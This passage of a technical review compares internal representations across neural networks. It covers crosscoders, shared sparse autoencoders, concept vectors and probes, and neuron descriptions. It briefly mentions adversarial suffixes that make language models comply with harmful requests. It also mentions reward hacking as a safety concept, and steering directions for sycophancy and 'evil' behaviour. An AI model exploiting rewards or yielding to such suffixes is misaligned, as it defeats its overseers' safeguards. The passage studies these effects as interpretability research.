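Despite the zero, all four encoders still shared 49 of their 128 active latents on a typical input. Gemma's encoder used only 7,719 latents, while the others each used about 23,000 to 31,000. Pairs that included Gemma could therefore be compared only on this small set of frequently active latents, and their median correlations were 0.74 to 0.77. In the other three pairs, most of the latents compared were rarely active, and the median correlations were 0.00. The joint selection had been limited to about 7,600 latents, so it hid the disagreement about the rest.

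### The preference for shared latents

Joint training also favours latents that represent features shared by both networks. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more active latent. One feature explains 1 unit of variance in each network, and another explains 1.5 units in network A and none in B. Representing the shared feature lowers the total error by 2, compared with 1.5 for the exclusive one, so training tends to learn the shared feature even though the exclusive one explains more of the variance in A.

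Jiralerspong and Bricken credit Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating this preference, and confirmed it themselves on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each network. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. With Llama and Qwen, almost no latents belonged to one model alone. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average $R_i$ of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17.

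A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and split one shared feature into two latents, each of which looks exclusive to one network. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues (2025) found that top-k selection on the pooled code strongly discourages such splitting, because a split feature takes up two of the $k$ places. Splitting could still happen when some features are much stronger than others. Two latents for a strong feature let the crosscoder reproduce each network's own noise in it, which may reduce the error more than adding a weak feature would.

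Because of these effects, the fraction of a crosscoder's latents that look shared does not measure how much two networks have in common. To find more differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

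Because the design imposes exclusivity, exclusivity also needs an independent test. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations to transfer a latent's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model by adding its version of the direction to its activations as it generated text, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Effects transferred less well for the reserved latents than for the most lopsided latents of an ordinary crosscoder. One reserved latent in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

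### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "alignment" for two different properties. Let $E_A$ and $D_A$ be the encoder and decoder for network A, and $E_B$ and $D_B$ those for B. For activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ on the same input,

$$\text{translation:}\;\; D_B(E_A(h_A)) = h_B \qquad\qquad \text{concept consistency:}\;\; E_A(h_A) = E_B(h_B)$$

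Translation means that B's decoder can rebuild B's activations from A's code. A match between latents requires concept consistency, which means that the two encoders produce the same code.

If each autoencoder also reconstructs its own network perfectly, consistency implies translation, because $D_B$ receives the same code from either encoder. The reverse holds only if $D_B$ never maps two different codes to the same activation vector, which can fail when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions. If the two encoders describe the same vector with different directions, as in the earlier example of (1, 1), translation is perfect even though the codes share no active latents.

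Dhimoila and colleagues measured both properties on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and their captions), and a vision transformer trained to classify images. To score consistency, they trained a classifier on a few latents of one model and applied it unchanged to the same-numbered latents of another. The consistency score also includes two tests of whether removing latents removes the expected information. The translation score combines reconstruction across models with similar tests on the latents' directions.

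| Training objective | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for either translation or consistency gave little of the other. The pattern was weaker in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, where training for translation gave scores of 0.66 for translation and 0.31 for consistency, and training for consistency gave 0.23 for translation and 0.67 for consistency. The 0.602 in the table may be unreliable, because in the same run, classifiers built on latents scored zero on the models they were trained on, which is hard to reconcile with 46% accuracy after transfer to another model.

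In an artificial experiment by Dhimoila and colleagues, training for translation did align the latents. Of the features that two artificial networks shared, 97.5% ended up at the same position in both dictionaries, compared with 2.5% after training for reconstruction alone. These dictionaries had at most 64 latents for 64 dimensions, so different codes need not produce the same activations, while the dictionaries for the vision models had eight times as many latents as dimensions. The different results fit the theoretical argument, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

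### Pooled codes and separate encoders

Dhimoila and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the three vision models. Its consistency score was 0.794 with pooled codes and 0.000 when each encoder was used alone.

The 0.794 measures only how well the classifiers and removal tests work on the pooled code, not agreement, because the classifier moves from one code to an identical one. The 0.000 looks worse than it might because the benchmark sets two of its three components to zero when classification accuracy falls below about 10%. But the average could only be 0.000 if the accuracy itself was close to zero.

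The encoders still worked for their own models. The score for how well the latents describe a single model fell only from 0.887 to 0.860, so the loss was mainly in the correspondence between models. Pooling allows this because different encoders can supply the values of different latents. If A's encoder contributes 2 to latent 17 and B's contributes nothing, both decoders can still use the pooled value. When B's encoder is used alone, latent 17 is inactive.

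The universal autoencoder, which trains for translation, scored 0.731 on translation and 0.435 on consistency. Dhimoila and colleagues' own method, the Coupled SAE (CoSAE), keeps the encoders separate and trains for both properties. It scored 0.732 on translation and 0.795 on consistency. It needed paired inputs for only 1% of the data, and for the rest it required only that the overall distributions of activations and latent values be similar across models. Without any pairs, the consistency score was 0.000, because two unrelated latents can have the same distribution of values and the pairs are what establish which latents correspond.

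To check whether the scores mean anything to people, Dhimoila and colleagues showed eight volunteers the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model. The volunteers then chose the more similar of two sets of images from another model. One set belonged to the same-numbered latent and the other to a random latent. Over 2,063 trials, the results were:

| Latents | Correct choices |
|---|---|
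| From separately trained autoencoders | 51.7% |
| From jointly trained autoencoders, classifier fails to transfer | 58.6% |
| From jointly trained autoencoders, classifier transfers | 66.5% |

Adjusted for differences between participants and between latents, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high when the classifier transferred as when it did not, and 2.75 times as high as for separately trained autoencoders. The raw percentages give smaller ratios, about 1.4 and 1.9, because some latents were much easier to judge than others.

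The benchmark therefore tracks human judgement to some extent. But even in the best group, people chose the wrong answer a third of the time, although it was a random latent that should have been easy to reject. Many latents that pass the automatic test apparently do not look alike to people.

### Encoders that select alone

SharedSAE trains its encoders to work separately, so Ognev and colleagues could test it by having each of the four encoders read its own model's activations and select its own 128 latents. The median correlation between models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 between latents from separately trained autoencoders and their best matches. On average, the four encoders had 59 of their 128 latents in common.

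To estimate how much agreement would arise by chance, Ognev and colleagues shuffled the latents 100 times, exchanging only latents that a model used about equally often. After shuffling, the correlations were around zero and only about 3 of the 128 latents coincided. The real results exceeded those of all 100 shuffles. The effective number of models using each latent is a nearly useless measure of agreement, because it was 3.88 out of 4 before shuffling and still 3.65 afterward.

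These controls rule out joint selection at test time and similar frequencies as explanations, but not training. At every training step, the same latents were selected for all four models, and the loss rewarded values that let the decoders rebuild the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria, the choice of latents and the similarity of their values. In an earlier configuration, removing the reward for rebuilding other models' activations reduced the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698.

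A comparison within one model supports the same conclusion. Two autoencoders that Ognev and colleagues trained separately on Qwen3 had a median best-match correlation of 0.77. If these correlations measured only what networks share, the 0.785 across four different models would mean that they have slightly more in common with one another than Qwen3 has with itself. The 0.785 is therefore partly a result of training the encoders together, and the factor of 1.8 is better evidence that joint training works than that the models agree.

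The latents' directions are a more independent source of evidence, because the loss doesn't directly reward similar arrangements of directions in different models. Ognev and colleagues measured how well the directions of corresponding latents line up after the best linear adjustment of both spaces, and found a score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. A second measure, based on the distances between latents, was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs. The directions agree more than expected by chance, but much less than the activations do.

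### Transferring descriptions

Training did not use verbal descriptions either. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe each one from the text that most strongly activated it. They scored every description in each of the four models. The scores included clarity (whether the description is specific and unambiguous) and responsiveness (whether the latent's activations correspond to the described concept).

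With descriptions written from examples selected jointly across the models, about 17% of latents had a description that reached the required clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. These descriptions averaged 0.85 for clarity and 0.57 for responsiveness across all four models, and 0.98 and 0.64 in the models where they met the requirement. Writing a description from each model's own examples and keeping the clearest raised this share to 30%, and these descriptions transferred slightly better.

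Descriptions that work in one model therefore usually work in the others, at least for the minority of latents that have a good description. The drop between models is probably somewhat larger than these averages suggest, because the averages include the models in which the description qualified. The separately trained autoencoders also had low coverage, with good descriptions for between 4% and 10% of latents in each model.

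In another test, Ognev and colleagues compared descriptions written independently for each model, and all four descriptions agreed for 88 of 90 latents. But they had chosen most of the candidates partly for high correlations and broad use across models. The result therefore shows that well-matched latents can share a description, but it doesn't establish how often shared latents do.

### From a learnable code to a code in use

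To address the objection that training creates the agreement, Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached models that had played no part in its training, giving each a new encoder and decoder. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it later, the median correlation was again 0.785. Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated company, could be reconstructed as accurately from the frozen dictionary as from its own autoencoder.

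But the new encoder learns from the latents that the original models select, so training imposes the correspondence here too. The experiment shows that a single-layer encoder can predict those latents from a new model's activations.

That is still a real finding, because training can't create a correspondence where none exists. In all five runs where Dhimoila and colleagues gave two artificial networks no features in common, training for translation and consistency produced no latents that passed their statistical test for sharing. However, the features in that experiment were independent, whereas language models that read the same text always have related activations. In Ognev and colleagues' experiments, a linear map from one model's activations to another's explained 61% of the variance without any dictionary, compared with 73% for the shared code.

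Jiralerspong and Bricken provide evidence that does not rely on the latents' activations. They started with directions, found without a crosscoder, that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucinate. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of these directions. They translated each direction into Qwen by finding the shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaging those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This is evidence that directions can be translated between the two models, but such a translation can work even if the individual latents are not features of either model.

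A shared latent is a value that an encoder can compute from each network's activations. Suppose two networks both retain the number of letters in the current word, but neither uses it. A shared dictionary could still include a latent for word length, and it would correlate almost perfectly across the networks. The number of shared latents doesn't show what the networks use either. Ognev and colleagues found that only 24 of 32,768 latents respond in just one model, but their training rewards latents that work for all four models.

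Ognev and colleagues also tested whether a latent has the same effect on each model's output. For each of 280 selected latents, they added the latent's direction to the activations of all four models and recorded the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement because it doesn't count equivalent words in different languages. A latent for rock layers, for example, promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Even so, the latents' effects matched much less closely than their activations, though the latents had been selected partly because their activations matched well.

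## Concepts named in advance as the unit of comparison

A dictionary gives researchers thousands of latents, which they then have to describe. Researchers can instead start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for it in each network. They then compare whatever represents honesty in network A with whatever represents it in network B, without having to match individual neurons or latents. However, the researchers supply both the concepts and the examples of them, and either can influence the result.

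### Finding a concept in one network

The procedure starts with two sets of inputs, one where the concept is present and one where it is absent. Run the network on both sets and record the activation vectors $z$ of one layer. A linear probe is a classifier with a direction $v$ and a constant $b$, which predicts that the concept is present when $v\cdot z + b > 0$. The usual training method, logistic regression, minimises

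$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(v\cdot z_i+b)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(v\cdot z_i+b)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if input $i$ contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The direction $v$, scaled to length one, is a concept vector. A simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activations of the two sets:

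$$v = \mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose one neuron carries the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The averages differ only in the first neuron, so the difference in means is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels the noise. The cosine between these directions is 0.71, even though both come from the same network and examples. A comparison between networks should therefore use the same method on both.

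### Comparing relations between concepts

As with latents, a cosine between concept vectors from different networks means little, but one can compare how the concepts relate to one another within each network. One computes a table of cosines between every pair of concept vectors for each network, then correlates the two tables. Rotating either space leaves its table unchanged, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

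Here is an example with three concepts and made-up vectors:

| Concept | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Empathy | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Formality | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The cosines are:

| Pair | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and empathy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Warmth and formality | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Empathy and formality | 0.00 | −0.48 |

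The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.93. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 1 because the three pairs have the same order in both networks. Yet empathy and formality are unrelated in A and fairly opposed in B. Three values would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so the method needs many concepts.

### A thousand concepts from stories

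Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. They paired every concept with an opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking (exploiting a reward system without doing the task), because a concept's name alone does not determine its direction. For example, contrasting calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, mainly gives a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion. Contrasting it with anxiety gives a direction closer to what people mean by calm.

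Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories from the two sides share their characters and situation. The researchers ran other models on the stories, averaged the residual stream activations over each story, and took the difference in means between the two sides.

Scherbakov and colleagues then compared Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B by correlating each concept's 1,035 cosines in one model with the same cosines in another. The median Spearman correlation was 0.987, and 90% of concepts were above about 0.967. Procedural concepts agreed least, with a correlation of 0.868 for preferring an exact mathematical solution to an approximate one. The researchers conclude that any one of the three models can be used in place of the others for broad questions about which concepts are close together.

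They also checked whether the vectors depend on details of the stories. For some checks, the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random story with the concept scores higher than a random story with its opposite. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Vectors from two separate halves of the stories | Cosine 0.994 to 0.995 |
| Vectors from different prompt formats | Cosine 0.90 to 0.98 |
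| Test on a language left out of the extraction | AUROC 0.997 to 0.999 |
| Test on a genre left out | AUROC 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Test on the other story-writing model | AUROC 0.993 to 0.998 |

The researchers also searched beyond the stories, in chat logs and web text, for passages that scored high on each vector. A language model confirmed at least one real example of every concept in every model, which is a weak test. It confirmed at least 64 examples for about 90% of the concepts.

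### How much the stories contribute

All three models read the same stories, so their tables might agree because of the stories alone. Stories on opposite sides of a pair often use different words. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier from word frequencies, without any neural network, and it separated the two sides of a typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986.

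A simple model shows how far this could go. Imagine two networks that do nothing except give each word $w$ a random vector $e_w$ and average these vectors over a story. Let $\delta_k(w)$ be the difference in the frequency of word $w$ between the two sides of concept $k$. Then

$$v_k=\sum_w \delta_k(w)\,e_w, \qquad \cos(v_j,v_k)\approx\cos(\delta_j,\delta_k)$$

because random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With $d$ dimensions, the typical error is at most about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. The two networks would have almost identical tables, even though neither had been through any training or represented anything beyond individual words. Scherbakov and colleagues' comparison of tables has no baseline from word counts or untrained models, so it's unclear how much of the 0.987 arises this way.

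Two of their controls address this problem. For ten concepts, they replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" and extracted the vectors again from Qwen. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but one, for a push towards utilitarian reasoning, fell to 0.78. Most of these vectors therefore don't depend on a handful of words, though thousands of other words remained. The test on a language left out is stronger, because Mandarin and Russian stories have hardly any written words in common and a network of random word vectors would fail it. The real vectors therefore contain more than word counts, but this doesn't establish how much of the agreement between tables comes from that additional information.

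The tables may also agree mainly about very broad distinctions. In Qwen, six contrasts account for 64% of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, after scaling each to length one. The largest, which roughly separates good from bad, accounts for 24%. The same six contrasts appear in the other two models. Their influence on the table is even greater. If contrast $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the squared length, then

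$$\sum_{j,k}\cos^2(v_j,v_k)\;\propto\;\sum_i p_i^2$$

so large shares count disproportionately. From the shares that Scherbakov and colleagues report, the six contrasts account for roughly nine tenths of the table's squared cosines. Two models that agreed on these contrasts and on nothing else could still have tables that correlate at about 0.9. The observed correlation is higher, which suggests that the models share some finer structure too. Subtracting the six contrasts from every vector and comparing what remains would be a better test of that.

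The vectors also differ in which words they make more likely. The 20 words that a concept's vector promotes most in one model had an average overlap of only 0.028 with the 20 from another model, compared with 0.001 for unrelated concepts. The models' different vocabularies explain part of the low overlap, but it was still only 0.055 among English content words.

### What a probe's accuracy can rest on

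A probe can be accurate without having found the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* on an image classifier with 148 concepts, including horses. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled as containing horses. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 images from ordinary images without horses.

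The second probe was trained without any images of horses. Even so, probes of this kind detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Training on the misleading images alone therefore gave 24 of the 31 percentage points that ordinary probes gain over guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

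Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, meaning cues that tend to accompany the concept but aren't part of it. However, the first probe selected the second's training images, so their directions would be somewhat similar even if no particular cue was responsible. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can't confirm what a probe detects, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary probes rely on such cues.

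Correlated cues are a particular problem when comparing networks because they come from the images, so they are the same for every network. If most photographs of horses include grass, the horse probes of two networks may both respond to grass. Only images that show one without the other, such as a horse on a beach, would expose the mistake, as with the detectors of fur and dog bodies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose checking whether the probe responds to the part of the image that contains the object.

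Even an accurate probe may not identify a stable direction. With only eight stories for each side of a concept, Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors had median AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors extracted from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

Probes can also succeed by memorising their examples. With 100 training images and far more dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, and all 148 ordinary probes fitted their training images perfectly. Researchers check for memorisation with a control task. In language, for example, they give each word a random label, train a probe to predict the labels, and test it on new sentences containing the same words. A probe that succeeds has memorised the words, so its accuracy on a real concept could also come from memory. A control task can't detect a misleading cue like grass, though, because random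 labels have no such cues.

None of these checks tests whether the network uses the information a probe reads out. Researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a great deal of information in network activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that the presence of information alone supports only limited conclusions.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested their vectors by steering the models with them. A language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2, combining how strongly the text expressed the concept with its relevance and fluency. At the best settings, the average scores were between 1.18 and 1.27.

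Interventions need their own controls. In another experiment, the researchers used prompts with suffixes designed to make models comply with harmful requests, then steered the models away from the safety-related concepts that the suffixes affected most. This reduced Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering in random directions reduced it to 0.377. Llama's score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The chosen directions therefore had a larger effect than random ones in both models, although random directions also lowered Qwen's score substantially. Adding a vector can show that a network responds to it, but not that the network normally relies on that direction.

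### Concepts missing from the list

Two networks could match on every concept in a list and differ in everything else. Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to safety, and they acknowledge that the resulting directions don't fully explain how a model works. The choice of concepts also affects the score. For example, a list with many near-synonyms for kindness and cruelty gives a lot of weight to a distinction that all the models probably represent.

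Programming languages avoid this problem because their grammar supplies a list of constructs. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) uses these constructs to compare two language models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts. The concepts are the constructs whose keyword can also appear outside its grammatical role.

For each concept, such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained it and varied everything else. Let $A$ be the set of units in a layer that were active on all these prompts, and $B$ the set that were active when the keyword appeared outside its usual role, in a comment for example. The measure is the fraction of units that respond to the construct but not to the keyword alone:

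$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

The concepts ranked similarly by this fraction in the two models, with Spearman correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the same constructs get dedicated units in both models, but in different layers.

This compares the share of active units each model devotes to a concept, and both models could devote 20% to `for` loops yet represent them quite differently. The prompts may also explain some of the agreement, because Wilam finds that the fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous the keyword is, which is a property of the programming language. The difference in layers could partly reflect the method, because Wilam counts a unit as active if its value is above 0.5 or below -0.5, and the typical size of activations can vary between models and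 layers.

### Letting a network supply the concepts

Natural images have no grammar from which to name concepts in advance. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) instead extracted concepts from one image classifier and looked for them in another.

They took the images that a network assigned to one class, such as blue jays, cut them into patches, and recorded the activations in a matrix $A_1$ with one row per patch. They then approximated this matrix as a product:

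$$A_1\approx U_1W_1$$

Each row of $W_1$ is a concept's direction, and each column of $U_1$ gives one concept's strength in every patch. One concept might be strong in patches that show a blue jay's tail, and another in patches that show the sky.

To look for these concepts in a second network, the researchers recorded its activations $A_2$ on the same patches and fitted a sparse linear map $M$ that predicts the strengths:

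$$\min_M\;\frac1n\|A_2M-U_1\|_F^2+\lambda\|M\|_1$$

A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. The researchers also predicted $U_1$ from the first network's own activations, which gives a same-model ceiling for each concept.

The map is in effect a set of probes that use the first network's concepts as labels. A high score therefore shows that the concept can be read out of the second network, but not that any single direction there plays the same role. Because the labels no longer depend on what a person thought to include, the method can reveal concepts that one network has and the other represents poorly. Kondapaneni and colleagues report finding such concepts and link some to differences in the models' behaviour.

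They made that link by replacing the strengths of one concept in the first network with the second network's predictions, rebuilding the activations, and having the first network classify the result. They compared this with the result of using the first network's own predictions. The comparison measures how much the second network's version of the concept differs in ways that affect the first network's classifications. It doesn't establish whether the second network itself uses the concept.

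Kondapaneni and colleagues also warn against judging a match by the images where the concept is strongest. Squared error penalises mistakes on large values most, so the fitted map tends to get those images right. Two versions of a concept can therefore share their top images but be uncorrelated on the rest. To show the differences, the researchers display the images where the prediction is much too high or much too low.

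### Object dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted concepts from every network in a large collection and measured how often each one recurs. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated the similarity between every two images from the distance between their activations in the second-to-last layer. They then approximated the resulting table $S$ with 50 dimensions:

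$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and each value in it measures how strongly one image belongs to that dimension. Requiring the values to be nonnegative rules out most rotations of $W$, which would otherwise fit equally well. Every model's dimensions cover the same images, so we can compare dimensions directly across models.

The researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one by squared cosine. Since lists of non-negative values always have some similarity, they used shuffled images to correct the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models.

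The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the extraction on the same model gave a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the score achievable with no difference between models. Random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. The low score for pixels makes it unlikely that the shared dimensions simply reflect which photographs have similar colours and layouts.

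The images may still contribute in another way, because the collection contains 12 photographs of each kind of object. The most universal dimensions mostly separate kinds of object, while the least universal mostly vary among photographs of the same kind. The ranking of models by universality stayed similar with cluttered scenes from another collection (correlation 0.81). That supports the ranking but doesn't show that the same dimensions reappeared.

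Mahner and colleagues found that architecture, size and accuracy did not explain how universal a model's dimensions were, and concluded that no single design choice explains it. Training did have some effect, though. In a group of networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task, average universality scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the type of task. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest in this group. The median for the whole collection was 0.22.

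Volunteers examined the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Yet universality had almost no correlation with how much a dimension contributes to its model's table of similarities (0.01 over all dimensions). The dimensions that people can't name therefore contribute about as much as the ones they can, but a list of concepts written in advance would probably leave out most of the ones they can't.

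## Whether matched units share a meaning

Volunteers could name most of the object dimensions that recur across vision models, but this does not show that a dimension and its match in another model mean the same thing. The usual argument for a shared meaning is that two units fire together, so they detect the same thing, and therefore mean the same thing. Any of these steps can fail, and many of the relevant experiments examine only one unit of a matched pair.

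### Wolves and snow

Suppose network A has a unit that fires on every image with a wolf and on nothing else, and network B has a unit that does the same for snow. A researcher runs both networks on 10,000 images:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 90 | 10 |
| No wolf | 10 | 9,890 |

If a unit has the value 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, each unit fires on 1% of the images and both fire on 0.9%, so their correlation is

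$$\rho = \frac{0.009 - 0.01^2}{0.01\times 0.99} \approx 0.90$$

This is well above the thresholds that neuron-matching studies use, although the units detect different things and neither makes a single mistake.

Suppose B also has a faulty wolf unit, which misses 10 of the 100 wolves and fires on 10 images without wolves. It and A's wolf unit both fire on 90 images, so the correlation between them is also 0.90. On this collection, correlation can't distinguish an imperfect wolf detector from a perfect detector of something else.

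A test set with 2,500 images of each of the four kinds in the table can distinguish a wolf unit from a snow unit, because it makes wolves and snow independent. The two perfect units each fire on half the images and fire together on a quarter, so their covariance is $0.25 - 0.5^2 = 0$ and their correlation is zero. If the faulty wolf unit's error rates stay the same, its correlation with A's unit is still about 0.90.

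The researcher has to think of snow as an alternative to wolves and find images that show one without the other. As with the detectors of fur and of dog bodies, more images of the original kind would not separate the two. Even if the new images rule out snow, B's unit might be responding to pine trees.

### Concepts that apply to the same things

Terms with different meanings can be co-extensive, which means that they apply to exactly the same things. W. V. Quine gave a standard example in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning but may apply to exactly the same animals. If they do, a unit that detects hearts and a unit that detects kidneys would have a correlation of 1 on any collection of real animals.

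Researchers can invent inputs, though. If they give a language model text about an imaginary animal with a heart but no kidneys, two units that had always fired together might respond differently.

Other pairs of concepts apply to the same things in every imaginable case. Every closed figure with three straight sides also has three corners, so a unit that counts sides and one that counts corners would give the same count for every such figure. Their counts might differ for a careless drawing with a gap at one corner. This would show that the units work differently, but one could also call the difference an error in one of them.

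If a unit's meaning involves more than the set of things it responds to, then showing that two units respond to all the same inputs cannot establish that they share a meaning.

### Patterns in the strongest examples

Researchers often describe a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. They ran BERT, a 2018 language model, on sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences that most activated various coordinates of its final layer. For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels were about characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

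The coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But the figure for random directions in the same space was 82%, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the network has a dedicated unit for it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to annotators' mistakes and to two properties of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. The coordinates in this experiment are not strictly neurons, so the result for random directions may not hold for feed-forward neurons.

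The experiment used a single network, but the illusion could easily affect matched pairs. If two networks both group questions about songs together, any direction pointing towards this group will have the same top examples in both networks. The two directions would appear to match on Quora, though they might have nothing in common on Wikipedia.

Using several collections reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron descriptions may avoid the illusion, partly because each set of top examples comes from at least two parts of the Pile. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

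### Descriptions beyond the strongest examples

A description can be wrong because the unit may fail to fire on things that fit it, or may fire on things that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested for both errors in descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions from the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained. They then had another language model write sentences with words that fit each description, and collected text on which each neuron fired.

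On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that matched their descriptions, and 50% of the words and phrases they fired on matched those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

GPT-4's scores did not reflect such errors because each score was based on only ten excerpts, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", and one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

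Huang and colleagues studied one network and no matched pairs, but their averages suggest that two units with the same description could fire on mostly different phrases. Suppose the description fits 100 phrases in a test. At those averages, each unit would fire on 64 of them, and the two units could have as few as 28 in common. Each would also fire on about 64 phrases that don't fit, and these could be completely different for the two units. The units might therefore share only 28 of the roughly 128 phrases that each fires on.

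A more direct test of a pair is to check whether each unit's description predicts the other unit's activations. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran half of this test in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, and trained one autoencoder on its vectors for astronomy abstracts and another on its vectors for computer science abstracts. They matched each of eight astronomy latents related to machine learning to the computer science latent with the most similar direction. A language model then used the computer science latent's description to predict when the astronomy latent would fire.

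The swap lowered the average correlation between predicted and actual firing by only 0.07, and the average F1 score by 0.06. The results for individual pairs were less regular, as these four show:

| Astronomy latent | Computer science latent | Cosine | Activation similarity | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.47 |
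| Regression analysis | Regression techniques | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Deep learning | Convolutional networks | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The pair with the most similar directions and activations had the largest drop, while a pair with almost no similarity in activations had no drop. This may be noise, since the language model judged only six abstracts per latent. The test was also easy, because almost any description that mentions machine learning would separate these abstracts from most astronomy abstracts. Swapping descriptions among unmatched machine-learning latents would show how much the match contributes.

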